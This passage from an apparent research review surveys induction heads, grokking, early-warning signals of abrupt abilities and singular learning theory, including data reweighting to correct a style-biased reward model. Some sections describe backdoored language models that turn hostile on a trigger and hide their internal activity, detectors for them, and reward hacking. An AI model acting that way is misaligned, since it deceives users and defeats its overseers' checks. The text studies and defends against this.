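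If each state is a token, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, then sᵢ · sₜ is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The prediction then adds up whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token, much as an induction head does. "One step of gradient descent" and "match and copy" can therefore describe the same computation, so evidence of optimization in this sense is not very alarming by itself. The inner process also reduces prediction error, which is what the training rewarded, whereas the safety worry is about an inner process with a different goal.

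The idea of these optimizers began as a safety concern, but later work took it in other directions. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that such an optimizer emerges in a one-layer linear transformer under a certain condition on the data, and shows that without that condition the trained model generally does something other than plain gradient descent. It reports no foreseeable direct social impact from its theory. Von Oswald's team had meanwhile applied the idea to model design, creating a layer that solves the fitting problem outright. *MesaNet* (2025) reports that language models built with a "Mesa" layer had the best or second-best average score on tests of in-context recall at every size tried.

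Third, Olsson and colleagues claimed that the transition could connect individual circuits to scaling laws. They called it a possible "Rosetta stone" because a single mechanism produced a visible change in the loss. They also suggested that one-layer transformers may depart from the usual scaling laws because these models have no induction heads.

Fittschen and colleagues have since measured how much the circuit helps a model learn. They first trained a 127-million-parameter model on English text, then reset everything tied to its vocabulary and trained it on English again. After 30 million words, it performed much better than a model that had started from random weights. Copying only the first layer and six attention heads of the circuit into a randomly initialized model gave 79% of this advantage, compared with 37% for the first layer and six random heads. A circuit built by hand, using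 a few measurements from the trained model but none of its weights, gave the full advantage and lowered the loss by about 0.23.

The advantage did not last, because the ordinary model soon formed induction heads of its own. In runs of 100 million words, the perplexity (e raised to the loss) advantage from English training peaked at about 30% and fell to about 4% by the end. This limits what the transition can explain about scaling laws, which mostly describe a model's final loss. The onset formula is more closely related to scaling laws, since Aoyama and colleagues fitted it much as Kaplan and colleagues fitted theirs, but it predicts when a circuit forms and does not explain a scaling exponent.

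### A template for research

Induction heads have clearly influenced how researchers work. Circuit research began earlier, in vision models, but induction heads gave language model researchers an example with a full explanation, a simple test and independent replications. Barez and colleagues use them as a case study for extracting features, tracing circuits and following a model through training. They point out that disabling a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that stage. Changing when the head forms can show whether it caused the ability to develop, which is a good reason to study training as well as the finished model. Researchers in singular learning theory have since used the circuit as a test case, steering its development by reweighting the training data.

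The smeared-key experiment also anticipated gradient routing, a possible safety method. A developer restricts which parameters can learn from chosen data, so that an unwanted ability forms in a known part of the network and is easier to disable later. Barez and colleagues call the smeared key the antecedent of this style of intervention, but that does not show that gradient routing's inventors got the idea from it.

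There is much less evidence that this research has affected decisions. A developer could in principle monitor a mechanism during training, set limits in advance, intervene when the model crosses them and check that the fix has lasted. Barez and colleagues report that no published system does all of this at scale. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that their formula could help developers choose training settings, but the aim would be efficiency. In their experiments, an earlier onset was associated with a lower final loss only up to a point.

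The worry about abrupt abilities reached company policy, since Anthropic's 2023 testing protocol linked to the paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues. Ganguli and Hernandez also worked on the induction head paper, so the ideas were circulating in the same group. But the linked paper's case for caution did not depend on knowing anything about attention heads.

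## Grokking and the search for early warnings of abrupt change

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorizing the training examples to generalizing correctly. A network can spend thousands of training steps building a working mechanism while its test scores stay poor, whereas induction heads improve a model's predictions about as soon as they form. This gave safety researchers hope that signs inside a network could warn developers of an abrupt change before it happened.

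### The delay

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (about 400,000 parameters) to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as they would on a clock with 97 hours. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network started with no information about size or order. It trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed almost no sign of generalizing to the other half until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right.

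The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the task was combining permutations and 25–30% of the table was used for training, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Going from 30% to 25% therefore multiplied that time by roughly five to eight. With larger training sets, the two accuracies rose closer together. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, more than halved the data a network needed compared with most other changes to training.

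### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles.

The method is easier to follow modulo 7, where 5 + 4 = 2. Let w be a seventh of a full turn, about 51.4°, so that 5 sits at angle 5w and 4 at angle 4w. The network represents each number by its cosine and sine, and combines them with a school identity:

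cos(5w + 4w) = cos 5w · cos 4w − sin 5w · sin 4w ≈ (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(5 + 4 − c)), which is largest at c = 2 because 9 and 2 are the same point on this circle. It does the same at other frequencies, such as 2w, and adds up the scores.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
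| Score at frequency w | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2w | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Modulo 113, one frequency would separate the right answer from the runner-up by only about 0.0015. A second frequency helps because its near misses fall on different numbers. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the network's outputs raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. This is unusually strong evidence for a mechanism, although the network is tiny.

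### Progress before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. For the "restricted loss", they kept only the five frequencies in the network's outputs and measured how well the network did. For the "excluded loss", they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples. Removing them raises the loss of a network that relies on the circle but hardly affects one that has memorized its data.

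| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training set) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; test loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall; training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorized answers; test loss drops suddenly |

Both measures changed thousands of epochs before test accuracy, which jumped only in the cleanup phase, when the new mechanism was already in place.

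Nanda and colleagues connected this to safety by citing earlier work in which reward hacking emerged when a model's parameter count increased by as little as 30%. That change occurred across models of different sizes, whereas grokking happens during the training of one network. In both cases, the hope is that developers could see a dangerous ability coming if it grows gradually while the test score stays flat. Nanda and colleagues presented their result as a proof of concept and acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when a jump would happen.

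### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network that already fits its training data would switch mechanisms. They proposed that more confident answers reduce the loss but typically need larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Training therefore gradually shifts the network towards more efficient mechanisms, meaning those that give confident answers with small weights. In their account, grokking occurs when a general rule is more efficient than memorizing but slower to learn.

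A network needs more weight to memorize more examples, but the weight it needs for a rule stays the same however many examples there are. If, to use invented numbers, memorizing took one unit of weight per 100 examples and the rule took 12 units, the rule would become more efficient than memorizing above 1,200 examples. Varma and colleagues call this threshold the critical dataset size.

They derived new predictions from the theory and tested them. As predicted, networks that could only memorize, because their labels were random, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence as the dataset grew, while networks using the rule did not. The most striking prediction was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when it is trained further on a small enough part of the same data. This happened in the experiments, and test accuracy fell from 100% to near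 zero. The fall came at almost the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory implied. They also thought that a network trained near this critical size might end up with a mixture of both mechanisms, which the theory permitted but did not require. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did.

These were advance predictions, so Chan's complaint that theory mostly explains what experimenters already know does not apply to them. But they concern where training ends up, not when a jump will happen. The theory is also incomplete. It depends on weight decay, and Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar preference even without weight decay. They also expect realistic tasks to involve many mechanisms with a wide range of efficiencies, whereas the sharp jump depends on having no mechanism between memorizing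 and learning the rule.

### Basins and misaligned regions

Two accounts from 2026 describe grokking geometrically, in the space of possible weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) treats memorizing and generalizing as two basins where the training loss is close to zero. It compares the basins by their learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, and the simpler basin is statistically preferable. Over 100 runs of a small network learning addition, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed. The estimate needs only training data, which is convenient for monitoring. But the theory covers only which basin is preferable, and the paper leaves the timing of the move between them to experiment.

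Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, had already tried to explain the timing of grokking by relating the delay to the change in free energy, which combines loss and complexity. Of the 500 networks he trained, 168 grokked, and their delays varied in the direction he expected, but the fit was poor. A second test, on a different kind of small network, was inconclusive. Even with a good fit, the calculation could not have forecast grokking, because it uses the network's state after the jump.

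Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, argue that grokking requires the region of weights that fit the training examples to overlap only partly with the region that fits the held-out ones, so that training enters the first region and reaches the overlap later. They used this idea to construct a case where grokking fails, by putting a + b and b + a on the same side of the split between training and test data. The training set was still half of the addition table modulo 97, but counting both orders as one sum, it held only about 2,400 different sums, compared with about 3,500 in a random split. The networks did not generalize in any of ten runs.

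This result complicates the use of progress measures, because some frequencies still became stronger than others in the networks that failed. Viewed alone, that change would have looked like slight progress towards the rule. The account helps to explain whether grokking can happen, but the timing depends on the learning rate, weight decay and starting weights, and the account gives no formula for their effect.

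### Warning signs without the algorithm

The original measures could not have predicted when the change would happen either. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the fully trained network, and a network with different starting weights may use different ones. A developer watching an ability emerge for the first time would not know which components to keep or remove to compute the measures.

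Their setting was also unusual because the network saw the same examples thousands of times. When they trained a network on five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. When they repeated only 700 examples, the network grokked. The fresh-data network still improved in bursts as it learned each digit of the answer, so abrupt change does not require grokking. But the long hidden delay seems to require limited data, and language models see most of their pretraining text only about once. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and the training setup somewhat non-standard.

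Other researchers have looked for signals that can be measured without knowing the algorithm. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) takes one training step on each of two batches of data, then compares the resulting weights with those produced by taking the steps in the opposite order. On a flat loss surface the order makes no difference, so a large gap indicates curvature. The gap rose before the jump in all 15 grokking runs on a bracket-counting task. On a command-translation task, Xu could detect a rise in 11 runs, and it came before the jump in all of them. The largest of these networks had about 1.5 million parameters.

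A signal near the start of training gives little information about when the jump will come. For the command task, Xu fitted the warning time as 0.149 · t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network groks. This formula can't be right for slow runs, because it gives a warning time longer than t itself once t exceeds about 39,000 steps, and the slowest run took about 115,000.

Other detectors have similar limits. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports 100 to 200 epochs of warning on two toy tasks. *ILDR* (2026) reports that the total size of the weights usually falls only at or after the jump, and uses a geometric signal instead. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) handles false alarms more carefully than most, but its held-out test had only 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not, and high readings also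 occurred without grokking.

### Forecasts with dates

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, set a stricter standard. A forecaster should state when the change will come and with what uncertainty, and should count false alarms in runs where it never comes. Working alone with one graphics card, Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in random seed. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads would predict the same timing for all 30. But the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit, appeared a median of 975 steps before a model could copy repeated text, and models that formed it earlier almost always learned to copy earlier. A threshold on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

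The 975-step gap changed with the learning rate and batch size, but the ratio of the copying step to the alarm step was more stable, typically about 1.19 across 80 runs. After an alarm at step 5,000, copying would therefore be expected at about step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed this rule before testing it at a new learning rate, where copying appeared within the forecast range in all five runs.

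Howe also prevented some models from learning to copy, for example by removing all repetition from their training data, and the alarm did not go off in those runs. But in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, it went off in all ten runs where copying was blocked. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in copying. A signal for grokking that needed no labels did worse. It had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in new runs it largely detected Howe's own changes to training.

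Like Aoyama and colleagues' formula, this method requires already knowing the mechanism, and Howe does not claim that it works on the most capable models. Companies also usually train such a model only once, without matching runs in which the ability is blocked.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) is the closest attempt on a larger language model. It examined ten copies of OLMoE saved during training. OLMoE is a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After the model had fitted a group of training texts, those texts' routes through the experts became more alike, and scores on related benchmarks later rose. Two measures of these routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 or more in absolute value. But Li and colleagues calculated the correlations only from the point where accuracy had begun its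 steady rise, so the measures track an improvement already under way. With at most ten copies, any two quantities that change steadily during training will also correlate strongly. The benchmarks covered mathematics, code, common sense and science, and the study did not test for a dangerous ability.

### Changes in belief and practice

Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism in their networks grew steadily for thousands of epochs. This counts against an early explanation of grokking, in which a network wanders at random among solutions that fit its training data until it finds one that generalizes. Varma's and Cullen's teams both base their explanations on competition between solutions. Grokking research has also made it harder to assume that nothing important is changing inside a network whose scores are flat, and it has made modular addition a standard test case for theories of training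 and proposed warning signals.

There is no similar evidence of an effect on safety decisions. None of these papers describes a developer who monitored such a signal during a major training run or paused a run because of it. Companies have dealt with the risk of sudden abilities mainly by testing often, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023. Testing does not require understanding the jump, but it can find an ability only once the model can display it.

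## Singular learning theory and its use in safety work

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, describes how Bayesian learning behaves when many parameter settings give the same predictions. Cullen's team used a quantity from the theory, the learning coefficient, to compare memorizing and generalizing networks. Researchers at Timaeus, the nonprofit where Jesse Hoogland works, hope to use the theory to control how networks generalize. Its core results are theorems about an idealized learner, so only experiments can show whether it helps with real networks.

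### Measuring complexity by volume

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which different parameter settings always give different predictions and any small change to the parameters has a measurable effect. Neural networks meet neither condition, so statisticians call them singular. In the two-weight network with output abx, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. In a larger network, two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the output. If the rest of the network ignores a neuron's output, the weights feeding into that neuron can take any value.

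Because of this slack, the number of parameters is a poor measure of how complex a trained network is. Watanabe's theory uses volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is less than ε above the trained network's own. For small ε, apart from a slowly varying logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the volume by 2^−λ, so locating a parameter setting whose loss is twice as close to the best takes λ more bits. A lower LLC means a simpler solution, because more of the nearby settings fit the data almost as well.

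*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two parameters, u and v, and an excess loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the region where the excess loss is below ε is a strip along the line u = −v. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length inside any fixed box stays about the same, so its area is proportional to ε^½ and λ is ½. With an excess loss of u² + v², the region would be a disc of area πε, and λ would be 1.

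| Excess loss | λ | Shrinkage in area when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 100-fold |
| u² + v⁴ | ¾ | about 32-fold |
| (u + v)² | ½ | 10-fold |

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller, because free directions contribute nothing and directions in which the loss rises very slowly contribute less than ½.

### Accuracy against simplicity

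A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It assigns a probability to every possible setting, and these probabilities, known as the posterior, shift towards settings that fit the data. The total probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^−F, where F is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's average loss on them. The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to n, but the penalty for complexity grows only with log n. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, while a more accurate one has L = 0.10 and λ = 30.

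| Examples (n) | F, simple solution | F, accurate solution | Posterior favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 307 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,276 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,345 | Accurate |

At 10,000 examples, the simple solution is still more probable by a factor of about e^84, despite its higher loss. The two solutions become equally probable at roughly 19,800 examples.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this trade-off to alignment. Suppose the behavior developers want is the complex solution, which is plausible if human values are complicated, and a cruder, misaligned policy is the simple one. Training could then favor the misaligned policy even though it fits the data less well. More data would eventually correct this, but only if the data distinguish the two policies. If both policies have the same loss, the difference in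 F is the difference in λ times log n, so more data of the same kind would strengthen the preference for the simpler one. With the values of λ above, the difference in F would grow from 138 at 1,000 examples to 276 at a million.

Like Hoogland's talk, the paper starts from the premise that developers align models by choosing training data. Because data affect a model's internal structure, and hence its behavior in new situations, only indirectly, the paper argues that developers need to know what structure a given change in data will produce. To the objections that such knowledge may be unnecessary or out of reach, it replies that people should not expect a shallow, empirical understanding of a powerful and dangerous technology to be enough, and that gaining a deeper understanding is no less necessary because it is difficult.

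The argument is weakest where it moves from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant that gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights that the posterior favors. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support.

### Skalse's and Vaintrob's objections

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. The theory predicts a preference for solutions with low λ, but the parameter-function map, which is how an architecture turns weights into functions, determines which functions have low λ. Skalse objects that the theory takes this map as given, even though whether the preferred functions generalize depends on it.

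He illustrated this with a model that has 15 parameters but can only produce polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Singular learning theory applies to this model, which is singular because many values of θ give the same polynomial. Five coefficients must be estimated from the data, and each contributes ½ to the learning coefficient λ, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the model can produce. λ therefore does not distinguish simple polynomials from complicated ones, although a smaller correction to the free energy favors coefficients of zero. The theory does not imply that this is a good model of images or text.

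Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has led much of the research on applying the theory to neural networks, replied that λ measures how much more information it takes, within a particular model, to refine an answer that is already almost right. He said it was never meant to measure a function's complexity in the abstract. He agreed that λ could differ from the length of the shortest program that computes the function, which is closer to what Skalse had in mind.

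Another defender of the theory found the polynomial example unrepresentative because its symmetries are the same everywhere, whereas in a real network, simpler functions can create additional symmetries. For example, a small network may compute a function whose graph is made of several straight pieces. If two neighboring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function, which gives the weights another direction in which they can vary freely. Skalse accepted that simpler functions probably have more of this freedom in neural networks, but pointed out that this is a fact about the networks and does not follow from the theory.

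Skalse seems to be right that singular learning theory leaves generalization unexplained. His objection matters less when the theory is used for measurement, since a safety researcher could still use it to compare two solutions within one architecture without knowing why the architecture works.

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob has raised an objection that also casts doubt on the measurements. The theory defines λ in the limit of infinite data, but real networks learn from finite data. Suppose we change the excess loss in the earlier example slightly, to (u + v)² + 0.000001(u − v)², with u and v between −1 and 1. Both directions now matter, so λ is exactly 1. But the second term never exceeds 0.000004, so at any tolerance well above that, the low-loss region still looks like a strip and shrinks as if λ were ½. A learner with n examples can distinguish losses that differ by roughly 1/n, so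 its effective λ would be about ½ at 10,000 examples and about 1 at a billion. We may therefore learn little from the exact coefficient about a network trained on a realistic amount of data.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with billions of weights. Edmund Lau and coauthors, including Murfet, devised an estimator that instead measures how much the loss rises when the weights wander around their trained values w*:

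λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

The sampler takes ordinary gradient steps, adds random noise to each one, and pulls the weights back towards w* with a strength γ. The product nβ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. If the loss is exactly quadratic, a direction with curvature μ adds this much to the estimate:

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

A sharply curved direction thus counts for almost ½ and a flat one for 0, as the definition requires. How much the directions in between count depends on the settings. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 on the Pythia language models. With those values, an idealized direction would count for 0.495 if its curvature were 1,000, 0.25 if it were 10 and 0.005 if it were 0.1.

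Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the estimator. Proofs that this kind of sampling converges require conditions that not all neural networks meet. The estimate should not depend on β in principle, but it does in practice, and the only theoretically justified value of β is too small to give stable results. For models with millions to billions of parameters, the estimates are in the hundreds, which the team considers unrealistic. The team therefore mainly compares estimates from different stages of one model's training, with the settings held fixed, and assumes that the errors do not distort the comparison.

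To check the estimates independently, the team tested how far each model could be compressed. By a rough argument from the volume formula, storing a model's d parameters with a loss increase of at most ε takes about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per parameter. A more complex model should therefore need more bits. The team rounded the weights of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the precision a model needed rose almost in a straight line with its estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98.

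This agreement is encouraging, but both quantities rise during training, and two unrelated quantities that increased steadily could also fit a straight line well. The team reports that plotting the required precision against the training step gives similar curves. The absolute values don't help confirm the relationship either, since if λ were 500 in the largest model, the formula's leading term would imply less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter.

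### Stages of training

Researchers have used LLC estimates to divide the training of small transformers into stages. In experiments that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, small language models first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and later induction and the matching of nested brackets. Changes in the trend of the estimated LLC marked the boundaries between stages. The estimates could not show what a model had learned at each stage, so researchers had to use other tests to find out.

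It is unclear whether such boundaries show up in larger models. Urdshals and colleagues found that the LLC rose smoothly in all but the three smallest Pythia models. But their earliest checkpoint was from step 2,000, and induction heads had formed in the Pythia models by around step 1,000, so the study could have missed that transition.

### From measurement to control

Timaeus's more ambitious goal is to choose training data that will produce a desired internal structure. Wang and Murfet call this patterning and describe it as the reverse of interpretability. It relies on susceptibilities, which measure how some property of a model would respond if one training example counted for slightly more. Let φ be the property, ℓ the loss on the example and L the average loss. Over sampled weights near the trained ones, the susceptibility is

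χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

If φ tends to be high at the settings that fit the example unusually well, giving the example more weight should raise φ, because it favors those settings. The sampler can therefore estimate the effect of every example without retraining the model each time.

Patterning then works backwards from a desired change in φ to the smallest adjustment of the examples' weights. To raise φ by 1 when three examples have susceptibilities of 2, −1 and 0, the adjustments are 0.4, −0.2 and 0, which give 2 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1. With several properties and thousands of examples, the adjustments are calculated using a matrix called the pseudoinverse. The developer then trains a new model on the reweighted data.

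Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit in a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. Earlier work had linked one pattern of susceptibilities to this circuit, and the tokens that stood out in the pattern mostly completed a repeated phrase. They trained four models at each of four weightings of these tokens. Giving the tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Doubling or quadrupling their weight made the heads form sooner and score higher on the standard test. Models trained normally usually had one induction head, while those with quadrupled weights often had three.

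The result confirms that the measurements identify relevant data. But anyone who knows what an induction head does could guess that removing repetition would prevent one from forming, and Aoyama and colleagues controlled the heads' formation in a similar way without singular learning theory.

The second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. Small transformers were trained to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data contained no strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models that ranged from pure counting to proper nesting, and looked for examples that affected the LLC of one solution more than the other. They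 generated more strings of each kind and trained 100 models on each dataset. The score is the average accuracy on the held-out strings, where counting fails.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings are correctly formed except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. As predicted, adding these strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution, and all 100 models learned to count instead. The "almost equal" strings narrowly fail the counting test, and the team expected them to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC of both solutions fell, with a larger drop for nesting. More models learned nesting, as intended, but not through the predicted mechanism. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data may have been too large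 for a method based on tiny adjustments.

Both rules give the same answer on every string in all three datasets, so the team changed how models generalized without showing them a string on which the rules disagree. Safety researchers would like to do the same where human judges cannot tell a truthful answer from a merely convincing one. But the team already had models that followed each rule and could check which was which, while developers have no verified pair of aligned and misaligned superhuman models to measure.

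### Correcting a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. By then the three researchers worked at Resolution, the nonprofit that several Timaeus researchers had joined. Reward models tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers, and models trained against them learn to produce such answers for higher reward. The team used Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 74,500 pairs of answers from public datasets, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred.

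The properties to change came from RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each question. In the Easy set the correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, in the Hard set the incorrect one is, and in the Normal set the styles match. The team chose weights meant to raise the loss on the Easy set and lower it on the Hard set. A more detailed version set separate targets for five subject areas, making fifteen targets in all. A separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, tests for harm to performance elsewhere.

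| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy on the Hard set rose by 14.2 points, and the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The model became much less dependent on style but no more accurate overall. Reweighting based on length alone overshot the target and hurt performance on RewardBench 2 far more, so the method did more than penalize length.

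The method also had a serious side effect. Accuracy fell from 96% to 52% on the Easy version of RM-Bench's requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair of answers, the team could look for the cause. It found 2,112 pairs in which the preferred answer was a full reply and the rejected one was a refusal less than half as long. The method had given these pairs unusually little weight, and restoring their normal weight reversed about two thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on the Hard set. This kind of diagnosis is perhaps the method's most useful feature for safety work, since it lets a developer inspect and correct the change before relying on it.

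The same three-target weights also raised Hard accuracy in other Gemma models, by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version. They raised it by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. A developer might be able to compute weights on a small model and use them on a larger one in the same family.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model, needs no training and improved Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points, though on a different model. The adjustments were far too large for the theory's approximation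 to hold. Some weights came out negative, so the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those cases. They conclude that the theory supplies the direction of the change, and that its usefulness for changes this large is an experimental finding.

### Detecting unusual mechanisms

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used the same sampling to try to detect when a model produces its output in an abnormal way, even if the output looks fine. They sample weights near the trained ones and record how the loss changes on the input under test and on a small set of trusted inputs that the model handles normally, taking the model's own output as the correct answer. If the losses rise and fall together, the model probably uses the same internal mechanisms for the test input and the trusted ones. A weak correlation suggests that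 it may be processing the test input abnormally.

The main tests of the method used backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. In one test, a language model gave a hostile reply whenever the prompt described the user as a software engineer. The method scored 0.98 at separating triggered inputs from normal ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best of four detectors based on the model's internal activity scored 0.76. When the attacker had also trained the model to disguise that activity, the method scored 1 and the best alternative scored 0.91. On backdoored image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 on a combined measure of protection and accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. The gap was smaller, 0.63 to 0.59, when the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training data.

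These are strong results against an attacker who knows how to fool other detectors. The method is slower than those detectors, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster monitor. Developers also need inputs on which they trust both the model's reasoning and its answers. The researchers did not test the method on deception that develops during ordinary training, which may be harder to detect than planted backdoors.

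It is also debatable how much credit singular learning theory deserves. The sampler came from that research, but the explanation for why the method works uses ordinary curvature. A backdoor must not change normal predictions, so it tends to depend on directions in which the loss on trusted inputs is nearly flat. That argument would apply equally well to a regular model.

### A test on Pythia-1B

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues at UCLA examined whether the geometry corresponds to the mechanisms that interpretability researchers find. They studied how the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets. They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLP layers using only interventions, such as disabling components. They then measured the local geometry of all 144 components in the model at 154 points in training.

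With its usual settings, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the resulting estimate described models that behaved differently from the trained one. Pulling the weights back hard enough to preserve the predictions made the estimate reflect only the sampler's starting assumptions. Ji and colleagues instead drew small random changes and kept those that preserved the predictions.

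In one experiment, average curvature was a weak guide to which components of a model were becoming important. Researchers compared changes in each component's average curvature with changes in how much the model depended on that component, and the median correlation was 0.51. When they replaced each component's own record of importance with the median record for the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50. Most of the apparent support for the theory therefore came from a trend that nearly all components shared.

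A count of tightly constrained directions, which is conceptually closer to the LLC, was more specific to individual components. Changes in this count correlated with changes in importance at 0.47 across components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 within it. Once a circuit component had formed, it seemed to grow stronger along directions that the data already constrained, which would not change the count. Missing such growth is a serious weakness in a tool for monitoring how abilities develop.

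The measurements also support Vaintrob's worry. As Ji and colleagues made the measurement more sensitive, the count kept rising and did not level off at a value that could serve as the coefficient. Within the region where predictions held, effects beyond ordinary curvature typically changed the count by about 0.03%, so the features that distinguish singular learning theory from older curvature measures contributed almost nothing to the estimate at this scale. The study covered one model and one artificial task, and the model chose the right closing bracket only about 60% of the time, so other models could behave differently.

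### Who uses the tools

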